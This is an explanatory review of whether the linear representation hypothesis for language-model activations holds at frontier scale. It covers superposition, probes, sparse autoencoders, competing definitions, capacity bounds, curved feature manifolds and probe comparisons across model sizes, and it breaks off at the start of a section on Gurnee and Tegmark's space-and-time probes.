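# Does linear structure in language model representations break down at frontier scale?

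## What it means for a representation to be linear, and what would count as a breakdown

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models represent features as directions in the space of their internal activations, which has thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The hypothesis matters most to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. If every feature has its own direction, researchers can detect a feature with a very simple classifier, strengthen or remove it by adding or subtracting a vector in that direction, and catalogue what a model represents by collecting these vectors.

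Researchers have run most of their tests for linear structure on small and mid-sized models with public weights, and nobody has settled whether the largest models have the same structure. This is partly because researchers have limited access to the largest models, and partly because they use "linear" for several claims that can be true or false separately.

### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

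A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds its result to. This running vector is called the residual stream, and interpretability researchers look for features there most often.

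A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but language models appear to represent far more features than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to show how this can happen. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent nine times in ten, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since an active feature produces a faint false signal along its neighbours' directions. This interference stays low when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same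 time.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on labelled examples to read one feature from activations. It computes a score w · h + b from the activation h, where the vector w and the constant b are learned. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, usually by adding a vector.

A probe requires a researcher who already knows which feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels: it is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, with its own vector dᵢ and its own activity zᵢ, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width. In the standard design, the activities z and the rebuilt activation ĥ are

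z = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a latent is either off or positively active. Training adjusts W, c, b and the dictionary to make the following quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the true activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises total latent activity, which favours solutions with few active latents. The constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. The equation for ĥ already assumes a large part of the hypothesis, because an SAE can only express an activation as a sum of vectors. Interpretable latents are therefore weaker evidence that activations have this form than they may seem.

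### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea is older than today's models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". The closest vector to the result is actually "king", and "queen" comes second, according to a footnote in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). Results on analogies of this kind also depend heavily on the test. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

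A second line of research began in 2016, when Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to the layers of vision models. They found that features such as the presence of a cat or a dog were easier to extract in deeper layers, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) recount in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

Elhage and colleagues combined these ideas in 2022 and gave the hypothesis the wording that most researchers now use. In their version, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are active with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, but the activation is linear in the features' strengths. Elhage and colleagues expected this mainly because each network layer applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. A neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a linearly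 stored feature in one step, while a nonlinear code would take several.

Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A large share of the papers they classified assumed the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two forms of the hypothesis in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak form holds that networks represent some or many features as directions, and the strong form that they represent all or the vast majority of features this way. Smith thought the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. He warned against inferring the strong form from the weak one, because researchers who look for directions will find them, and finding them reveals little about what else the network does. He also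 treated monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand in isolation, as a separate claim. A model could satisfy the strong form even if many of its directions meant nothing to a human reader, like a loop counter in a program.

Smith later reviewed his own essay and wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong outright. He objected most firmly to versions that include monosemanticity. He found it more defensible to claim only that directions are the network's main internal format, though he remained sceptical of that too.

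### Adding and scaling

Smith's two forms, like the original definition, assume that a feature is one direction. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 work, withdrew that assumption in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second claim much deeper and described it through two properties.

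A linear representation has two properties. The first is composition as addition, which means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their separate contributions. The second is intensity as scaling, which means that a stronger feature contributes the same vector, only longer. A feature can satisfy both without lying on a line. For example, a multi-dimensional feature, which needs a plane or larger subspace and cannot be split into independent single directions, can satisfy both. So can a feature manifold, which is a curve or surface in activation space along which a continuous quantity such as a date varies.

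Scaling a feature's intensity limits the shape such a manifold can have. If each point can grow or shrink in intensity, it defines a ray from zero (or from a fixed offset), and the whole manifold can shrink along these rays. A change in meaning must then be a change in the ray's direction. A code that stored meaning in a vector's length would violate this requirement, because a longer vector would represent a different value rather than a stronger presence of the same value.

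Olah drew the line here because the two failures would have different consequences. He expected most interpretability work to adapt with little change if features turn out to be multi-dimensional, but if activations do not add and scale, he thought it would be "back to the drawing board", even for basic matters such as how to interpret a network's weights. The note is explicitly informal, and Olah said he was not at all confident that its definitions would last. They are still the most useful ones for the question of scale, because they separate a failure that researchers could repair from one that would undo the method.

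### Seven weekdays on a circle

A representation can be linear in one sense but not in another. Suppose, for example, that the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, in a plane inside activation space, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at about 51.4°, Wednesday at about 102.9°, and so on round to Sunday. Researchers have found circular arrangements of weekdays in real language models, but the example depends only on the geometry.

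A probe for Monday can use Monday's vector as w. Each day's score is then the cosine of its angle from Monday. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday score −0.90. Any threshold between 0.62 and 1 separates Monday from the other days. By symmetry, the same construction works for every day, so linear probes trained on each of the seven days would all classify perfectly.

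Yet no single line preserves the order of the week. Projecting the circle onto a line flattens its two sides together, so days that are far apart in the week can land close together. On the line through Monday and the circle's center, for example, Tuesday and Sunday land on the same point. At most five consecutive days keep their order on any line. A linear regression that predicts the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, explains at most about 66% of the variance. A researcher could easily mistake that result for a noisy linear feature, even though the days lie exactly on a circle.

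Steering works less well, because moving forward a day is a rotation, and adding a fixed vector cannot reproduce that rotation everywhere on the circle. For example, suppose we subtract Monday's vector from Tuesday's to get a vector for "one day later". Adding it to Monday gives Tuesday by definition, but adding it to Friday gives a point whose nearest day is Thursday, one day earlier.

An SAE would not immediately reveal the circle either. With seven latents, one pointing at each day, it could reconstruct every activation exactly using a single active latent. The sparsity term favours this solution over one that uses the plane's two axes. Each latent would be interpretable, but no single latent would show how the days are arranged. As dictionaries grow, one latent may be replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A possible cause is that the narrower latents each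 cover part of one curve.

Elhage's pentagon, with five unrelated features packed into two dimensions, has the same outline as a circle of five ordered items, so we cannot tell from the arrangement of the points alone whether they are several one-dimensional features or a single two-dimensional one. Olah's note for Anthropic proposes looking at the positions between the points. If the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the positions between the days carry meaning, and it is more natural to treat the circle as one continuous feature. Neighbours in a pentagon of unrelated features have no such halfway cases. The distinction is a matter of degree, and Olah allowed that any multi-dimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones.

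A trained model's features can be linearly readable even when its representation is not linear. *Beyond Decodability*, a study of vision models, found that a linear readout can often recover features accurately from models trained from scratch, even though the representation as a whole is not a sum of parts. Linear structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse.

### One model, one layer, one feature, one dataset

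The question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no definite answer because the hypothesis has so many readings, which is Lee and colleagues' central complaint. The strong form is easy to refute, and they regard circular representations of weekdays and similar findings as refutations. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because it covers only "some" features, and anyone can reply that a counterexample is not one of them. Lee and colleagues propose making claims testable by specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset in advance.

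Their definition has a simple core. Let h(x) be the activation at the chosen layer for input x, and let f(x) be the correct value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a vector b for which

average error between W h(x) + b and f(x) ≤ ε

over the chosen dataset, where ε is a tolerance fixed beforehand.

Whether a representation looks linear can depend on how the feature is defined. Nanda and colleagues probed a small language model trained on records of Othello games to see whether its activations contained the state of the board. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested a nonlinear code. Probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%, so the activations did represent the board linearly, but by owner rather than by color.

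Proofs that training encourages linear structure, such as those by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, apply to the final layer, where the model turns its activation into next-word probabilities. But experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an unsolved problem. Researchers who cite the proofs to justify a probe on a middle layer are relying on results about a different layer.

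The survey also distinguishes between information that is present in an activation and information that the model uses. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, because later layers may not use what the probe reads. To test use, a researcher has to change the representation of the feature and check that the output changes in the corresponding way. In the best-known intervention, researchers increased the activity of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. A failed linear probe does not show that information is missing, because a more flexible probe may still recover it.

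The survey's definition improves on a slogan but leaves two gaps. Because it allows f(x) to be a vector, the weekday circle passes with zero error if the target is a pair of coordinates, but fails if the target is the day's number. The definition also tests one feature at a time, whereas Olah's first property concerns how features combine when many are present. A model could pass the survey's test on a thousand features and still combine them in some way other than addition.

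### Four hypotheses under one name

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that there was never a single hypothesis to test. Others had noticed the ambiguity. Veitch, who worked with Park on the final-layer proofs, began by trying to find out whether the hypothesis was true, and in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* he describes how he soon turned to what it even meant; he counted at least three notions in the literature. Yao and colleagues distinguish four versions by the mathematical object that stands for a feature. The weekday circle gives a different verdict on them:

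| Version | What stands for a feature | Weekdays on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A constant offset between pairs of activations | Fails: "one day later" is a different offset for each day |
| Decoding | A linear readout that recovers the feature | Holds for "is it Monday?", fails for the day's number |
| Superposition | A vector with a coefficient, added to others | Holds with seven vectors, one for each day |
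| Subspace | A line, plane or larger flat space | Holds with a plane, fails with a line |

They start their technical argument by asking when two sets of activations count as the same representation, a question the other definitions don't address. If someone stretched the activation space along its first axis by a factor of ten and adjusted everything that reads from the space to compensate, the computation would not change. A displacement of (1, 1) would become (10, 1), and a probe with weights (1, 1) would need weights (0.1, 1) to give the same scores. The two vectors, which were identical before the stretch, would then point in very different directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 instead of 1.

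A probe's vector and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Researchers often treat them as interchangeable, comparing them by angle or steering a model by adding a probe's weights to its activations. Yao and colleagues point out that this requires a particular way of measuring angles and lengths, which the hypothesis does not contain, though they do not call the practice illegitimate. They find a related slip in well-known work by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues added a vector to activations, where its length matters, and separately removed the vector's direction, where its length does not matter, then reported both results as evidence for one refusal direction.

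One reply, which the paper considers, is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs. This condition matters for questions about scale because a small model and a large one have activations of different lengths and share no common space, so a vector from one has no direct counterpart in the other. Researchers can still compare quantities computed separately within each model, such as a probe's accuracy or the number of dimensions a feature occupies. SAE reconstruction error is less reliable for comparison because it depends on the scale of each axis.

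Garg and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by analyzing mathematically how features are stored. They split the hypothesis into linear representation, which means that activations are sums of feature vectors, and linear accessibility, which means that a linear readout can recover each feature. They prove that linear accessibility is the stricter requirement.

### Four possible outcomes

The most useful distinction for deciding whether anything breaks down in large models follows Olah in separating additive representations from all others. In an additive representation, the activation is a sum of separate contributions, one for each active feature, and each contribution can have any shape.

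1. Single directions suffice. Nearly every feature has one direction, and an activation is the sum of the active ones. This is Smith's strong form, and under it a large enough dictionary could in principle be complete.

2. Representations are additive, but some features are multi-dimensional or curved. The weekday circle belongs here. An SAE can still rebuild the activations, but it does so by tiling, in which many latents cover one manifold and each is active on a short stretch of it.

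3. Representations are additive, but they contain more rare features than any dictionary can list. The form of the SAE equation is right and the catalogue is never finished.

4. Some features are not additive at all. What a feature contributes depends on which other features are present, or its meaning changes with its strength.

Another of Olah's notes for Anthropic describes the third outcome. An SAE with 13 million features had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the Claude model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such items, which implied at least a hundred times more features, each correspondingly rarer in the data. He compared these unfound features to dark matter.

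In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith disputes the inference that a model must have a feature for each thing it knows about. He argues that a model that can answer a question about a coffee shop need not have a dedicated vector for the shop. It may produce the answer through many small dispositions spread across its weights, much as a chess player can follow the rule for knights without consulting a written version. He also describes how a larger dictionary can contain more latents without revealing any new features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes with six vectors, a dictionary with spare capacity could instead record the nine combinations, such as red circle and red square, and each entry would look like a new, more specific feature. A rising count of latents is therefore poor evidence for a long tail of rare features.

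The fourth outcome has long come up outside interpretability, in arguments over how any network could represent structure. A plain sum of vectors doesn't record their order. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call such a sum a "bag of features" and observe that most computer programs use much more complex data structures. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a minimal example. If a network stores the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the sum of one vector for each number, it cannot distinguish that sequence from 2, 7, 1. Yet small networks learn to reverse such sequences perfectly.

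As a remedy, they propose binding, in which the network multiplies a vector for each number by a vector for its position and adds up the products. For the networks they trained, on sequences of six items drawn from 20 numbers, this takes 26 vectors instead of the 120 needed to give every number in every position its own. When they replaced the networks' internal states with states built from this formula, the output stayed correct 99.97% of the time. The formula also explained over 60% of the variance in activations when three open language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters processed simple subject-verb-object sentences. The language-model result is much looser, and the fixed sentence template makes the task easy.

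Whether binding counts as a breakdown depends on what counts as a feature. The representation is fully additive if the features are pairs, such as "2 in first place", but not if "2" and "first place" are separate features. Elhage and colleagues had already conceded that a nonlinear code can usually be redescribed as a linear one with more exotic features. A claim of additivity is therefore testable only if the list of features stays much shorter than the list of things they can combine to represent. Otherwise, every possible activation could be its own feature, and no experiment could produce the fourth outcome.

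The outcomes can also coexist in one model. It might represent a language as a single direction, the days of the week as a circle and the contents of a sentence as bound pairs, and also have a tail of rare facts. In practice, it then matters how much of the model's activity, and of the behaviour people care about, each outcome accounts for.

### What "frontier scale" means, and why the question is open

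Frontier scale is the size of the most capable current models. It has no fixed number because that size changes with new releases, and developers do not publish parameter counts for most frontier models. They do not publish the weights of most of these models either. Without the weights, outside researchers cannot compute the activations they need to train a probe or fit an SAE, so evidence about frontier models comes mainly from the developers.

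In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* observed that most research on scale concerned benchmark scores and that far less examined how internal representations change as models grow. It listed as an open question whether larger models are more or less likely to show linear characteristics, and noted that interpretability methods generally assume the answer. A list of empirical studies that Lee and colleagues compiled two years later suggests that the range of tested models had widened little. The language models in it are mostly open ones with roughly 100 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest with a stated size have 70 billion, and the only commercial model is Claude 3 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

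Results from one model do not automatically hold for the next. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe does not change while researchers gather evidence about it. A proper test of scale would hold the feature, the dataset and the tolerance fixed and vary only the model. This is hard to do in practice, because layer 15 of a 28-layer model has no exact equivalent in a 100-layer model, and a larger model may represent a different version of the feature. The Othello probes fell to 62–75% on a model that represented the board linearly, because they tested whether each piece was black or white, while the model tracked whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent. A probe that works on a small model and fails on a frontier one may also be testing for the wrong version of the feature.

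## What theory predicts as models grow

Outside researchers can't inspect most frontier models, but they could still use a theory of where linear structure comes from to predict what those models contain. If the structure follows from the way training works, it should appear at every size, but it could fail once a model represents too many features at a time if it depends on having enough dimensions for them. Researchers have made arguments of both kinds, and others that predict curved features in both small and large models.

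### Why training favours directions at the output

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives linear structure from the standard method for training a language model. The method combines the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities; the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the actual next word a low probability; and gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

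They assume that language has a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is royal and whether the person is female. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, and the next word, "king" or "queen", then settles gender too. The model has a vector f(x) for each context x and a vector g(y) for each possible next word y. It scores a word by the product f(x) · g(y), and the softmax gives

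p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / [sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all words y′]

When we compare two words in the same context, the sum in the denominator cancels:

log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

If the odds of a male word over its female counterpart are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are, then f(x) has the same inner product with "king minus queen" as with "man minus woman" in all those contexts. Two vectors that have the same inner product with every f(x) are identical within the space that the f(x) span, so gender has a single direction there. The assumption about the odds holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language.

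They therefore give another argument, which uses contexts that do settle the concept. If the text has established that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability close to zero. The softmax never produces exactly zero. It only gets closer as the gap between the two scores grows, so gradient descent keeps widening the gap. Let Δ be the difference between a female word's vector and its male counterpart's, and let f₁ and f₀ be the vectors for contexts that settle the gender as female and male. The simplified loss for each pair of words is

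exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

This is the loss for a linear classifier that has to separate f₁ from f₀. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a loss converges to the direction that separates the points by the widest margin. The two points are the same for every pair of words that differs only in gender, so every Δ turns towards the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between any two Δs tends to 1 as training continues. If the context vectors are trained at the same time, from suitable starting values, f₁ − f₀ also turns towards that direction.

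In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarities were between 0.97 and nearly 1. Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned better with the matching word vectors than with unrelated ones, though much less closely than in the simulations. The researchers suggest that abstract concepts may not always lie in one dimension.

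These theorems do not include model size as a variable. But a larger model that predicts the next word more accurately should match the assumed probabilities more closely, which suggests that linear structure at the output would become clearer as models grow, at least for yes-or-no concepts.

The same equations do not determine the angles between directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A leaves every score unchanged. This is the stretching problem that Yao and colleagues raised about probes and steering vectors. Park and colleagues' causal inner product addresses it by choosing A so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, have vectors at right angles. In these coordinates, we can treat the vector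 for reading a concept and the vector for changing it as one object. Researchers could use this to measure angles the same way in small and large models. But the method assumes that concepts already have directions, so it cannot show that a larger model keeps them.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, summarises a theorem about models that produce the same probabilities. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all of these models or in none of them. A small model and a frontier model produce different probabilities, so the theorem does not guarantee that linear structure in one also exists in the other.

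These results all concern the last layer. Jiang and colleagues treat f as a lookup table that gives each context its own adjustable vector, so their analysis leaves out the layers that compute f(x). An activation in a middle layer still has to pass through further nonlinear layers, so the log-odds are no longer a simple product with it. For the middle layers, where experiments find the clearest linear structure, the main argument is still Elhage and colleagues' informal one about what the next layer can read in one step. Larger models usually have more layers, so the proofs cover a smaller share of the network.

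### How many features a layer can hold

A different kind of theory, about how much a layer could store, does apply to middle layers. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng consider a layer of d dimensions that represents m features, at most k of which are active for any one text. They assume linear representation, so the activation is the sum of the active features' vectors, and ask how large d must be for the features to be recoverable.

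If any decoding method is allowed, the answer comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing about recovering sparse data from few measurements. A width of

d = O(k log(m/k))

is enough, where O means "at most a constant times". The standard decoder searches for the smallest set of feature values consistent with the activation, which no linear probe can do.

Under linear accessibility, each feature needs a probe vector whose product with the activation is within a tolerance ε of the feature's value. For this, Garg and colleagues prove that

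d = O(k² log m) is enough, and

d = Ω((k² / log k) · log(m/k)) is necessary,

where Ω means "at least a constant times" and the constants depend on ε. The square of k comes from interference. A probe picks up a little of every active feature, and in the worst case all k contributions push the same way. To keep their total below ε, each must stay below ε/k, and fitting many vectors with overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to (k/ε)².

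Suppose a model has 10 million features and 100 of them are active at once. With natural logarithms and all constants left out, the formulas give:

| How the features are decoded | Formula | Value for k = 100, m = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, enough | k log(m/k) | about 1,150 |
| Linear probes, necessary | (k² / log k) · log(m/k) | 25,000 |
| Linear probes, enough | k² log m | about 161,000 |

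These values are not estimates of the width a real model needs, because the missing constants can be large. For example, the random construction in the proof takes about 2.6 million dimensions at a tolerance of 0.5. The formulas do show how the required width grows. Doubling the total number of features to 20 million raises the sufficient width for linear probes by only about 4%, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it.

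A larger model can therefore store far more features without much extra width, so long as each text activates about as many as before. Representing more features at the same time requires substantially more width. Doubling the width lets k, the number of features active at once, grow by a factor of only about 1.4 if linear probes must keep working, but by slightly more than 2 if later computation can decode nonlinearly. A model that exceeded the limit for linear probes could still have perfectly additive activations, but the probes would give inaccurate results, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the activations were no longer additive.

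The same limit applies to the model's own neurons. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a function such as ReLU to each probe lowers the required width by at most a constant factor. They leave open what a decoder with several layers could do. They also show that a feature's probe vector can be almost at right angles to the vector that represents the feature, so a low cosine similarity between the two isn't evidence that linear structure is breaking down.

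The bounds are strict because they require every feature to be readable in every possible combination. In most combinations, the interference partly cancels. If 100 features with random directions are active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with about 7 billion parameters, their interference on an unrelated probe has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A detector with its threshold at 0.5 would raise around 7,000 false alarms across the 10 million features. At 11,000 dimensions, we would expect fewer than one. The width needed in the typical case grows in proportion to k, not k², so linear readout could still work in a model narrower than the worst-case bound, except for errors on unusual combinations of features.

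### Why some features should curve at every size

Garg and colleagues assign each feature one vector and a strength, and Jiang and colleagues treat each concept as either present or absent. But quantities such as dates and locations take many values, and two lines of theory predict that models will represent those values along curves.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space and that nearby values have nearby directions. A quantity with a beginning and an end, such as the years of a century, then forms a curve. A cyclical quantity, such as the day of the year, forms a loop.

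Modell and colleagues argue that a curve bends through more dimensions than it needs because bending lets the next layer compute more with a linear readout. Suppose z runs from −1 in 1900 to 1 in 1999. If the model stores only z, a linear readout can tell whether a year is early or late, but it can't peak in the middle of the century. If the model also stores z², the linear readout 1 − z² peaks there. Each further power of z makes more functions available and adds another dimension for the curve to bend through. This reason for curvature depends on linear readout. It doesn't weaken as a model grows, and it would be stronger for a model that computes more with dates.

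Modell and colleagues also prove that, if cosine similarity falls with distance between nearby values, lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between the values. They tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, one of the smallest models in wide use. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. When they instead measured time on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, distances along the curve matched with a correlation of 0.99. They chose that scale after the even one had failed, so the close fit is weaker support for the theory than the ordering is.

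A more specific prediction comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They trace the shape of the curve to how often words appear near each other. In ordinary text, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If we write these frequencies, suitably normalised, as a 12-by-12 table, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. Word embeddings learn the leading eigenvectors of their co-occurrence table, so month number t gets the coordinates

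a₁ cos(2πt/12), a₁ sin(2πt/12), a₂ cos(4πt/12), a₂ sin(4πt/12), …

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle. The other coordinates oscillate faster and have smaller amplitudes, which adds ripples to the circle. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. Anthropic had already found this shape for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

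The theory also explains why such features can look linear when probed. A weighted sum of sines and cosines can approximate a straight line, so a linear regression can recover the year from a curved representation. For a one-dimensional quantity such as time, Karkada and colleagues show that the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components the probe uses. For a two-dimensional map, halving the error takes about four times as many components. Their theory therefore predicts that linear probes can recover dates and places well from curved features, so good linear readout does not rule out curvature.

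Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle. Many other words vary with the season, and they supply enough information to restore the order. For instance, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August".

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives a sphere for celestial objects that matches one found in large language models. In all of these cases, the symmetry is a property of the text. Similar text has the same statistics when a larger model is trained on it, so the theory doesn't predict that the model's circles will straighten. If anything, its curves should ripple more, because a wider embedding has room for more of the small, high-frequency components.

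These proofs apply to word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in large language models, but a language model also adjusts its vectors to the context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the month vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer. The theory doesn't yet explain this. Modell and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of separate features. The curves in both theories are compatible with additive representations, but neither theory tests whether large models have them.

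### Facts that become linear through repetition

Models also store relations between things, such as which instrument a musician plays. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model retrieves such facts by a linear step. For each relation they looked for one matrix W and one vector b that turn the middle-layer activation s for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into the late-layer activation o that produces the answer, "trumpet":

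o ≈ βWs + b

They computed W by measuring how small changes in s affect o in each of eight examples, then averaging the results. The constant β corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the change. They then tested the map on new subjects and inverted it to find the edit to s that should make the model answer "guitar".

Hernandez and colleagues' dataset covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It failed for other relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, even though the model had answered every tested fact correctly. The map also worked poorly on the subject's initial embedding, before the early layers had added information about it.

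Part of the shortfall may come from the method. Hernandez and colleagues found no linear map from a subject to the answer's output embedding, the vector the last layer uses to score that word. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports finding such maps by fitting them with more examples per relation and a different objective. The maps were much stronger in middle and late layers than at the input. The 48% is the share of relations that one method found to be linear, and models may store more of them that way.

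Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a pattern to which relations become linear. They took 25 factual relations from the same dataset and counted how often each subject and its answer occurred together in the training text of three open models, OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They could repeat the count for OLMo at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, because its developers had released the training data and intermediate versions. They measured linearity by how often an edit through the linear map changed the model's answer as intended.

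In the OLMo models, this success rate correlated more strongly with the number of co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time when the average number of co-occurrences was above 4,447 for OLMo-1B, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 1,097 for GPT-J. Relations above these thresholds were very likely to be linear even early in training.

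The threshold is lower for OLMo-7B than for OLMo-1B, as expected if larger models store more of their knowledge linearly because they train on more text. But GPT-J, which is smaller than OLMo-7B and was trained on different data, has an even lower threshold. Merullo and colleagues mention a possible effect of scale but draw no conclusion from three models. They also only observed the frequencies and did not vary them, so a third factor could make a relation both common in text and easy to represent linearly.

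Even if frequency is the cause, more data would raise the number of linear relations without necessarily raising their share. OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, but edits through the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. A corpus ten times as large with the same mix of topics would bring that to 210, still far below the threshold of 1,998. The larger corpus would also contain facts that were too rare for the smaller model to learn, and these would have low counts too. A frontier model could therefore have more linear relations than any small model and also more relations that no linear map captures.

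### No predicted breaking point

None of these theories predicts a model size at which linear structure should fail. The capacity bounds come closest because they include a limit that a growing model could cross. To turn that limit into a size, researchers would need to know how many features are active at once in a real model, how that number grows relative to width, and how much interference the model can tolerate. They can measure some of these quantities in small models, but nobody outside the frontier laboratories can check whether the trends continue at the largest sizes.

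The theories can't predict when features would stop combining by addition, which is the most serious kind of failure, because none of them describes a model in which features combine any other way. Garg and colleagues assume that activations are sums of features, as do Modell and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues leave out the layers in which features might combine differently. Garg and colleagues name one version of this as an open problem, asking whether linear probes could still read features from a representation that isn't itself linear.

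## Linear probes compared across model sizes

Theory doesn't predict a model size at which linear structure should fail, so researchers have looked for trends by fitting the same kind of linear probe to models of different sizes. Most of these comparisons show better results in larger models. But a probe may score higher on a larger model either because the model stores a feature more linearly or because it has learned more about the subject. For example, a model that never learned where Ulan Bator is can't represent its location, linearly or otherwise.

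### Maps and dates in Llama 2

The best-known early comparison is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). It uses six datasets, each with roughly 20,000 to 40,000 entries. Three contain names of places (in the world, the United States and New York City), and three contain things with dates (historical figures, works of entertainment and newspaper headlines). Gurnee and Tegmark ran each entry through a model and saved the residual-stream activation at the last token. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the coordinates or dates from these activations. They repeated this at every layer of three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion.

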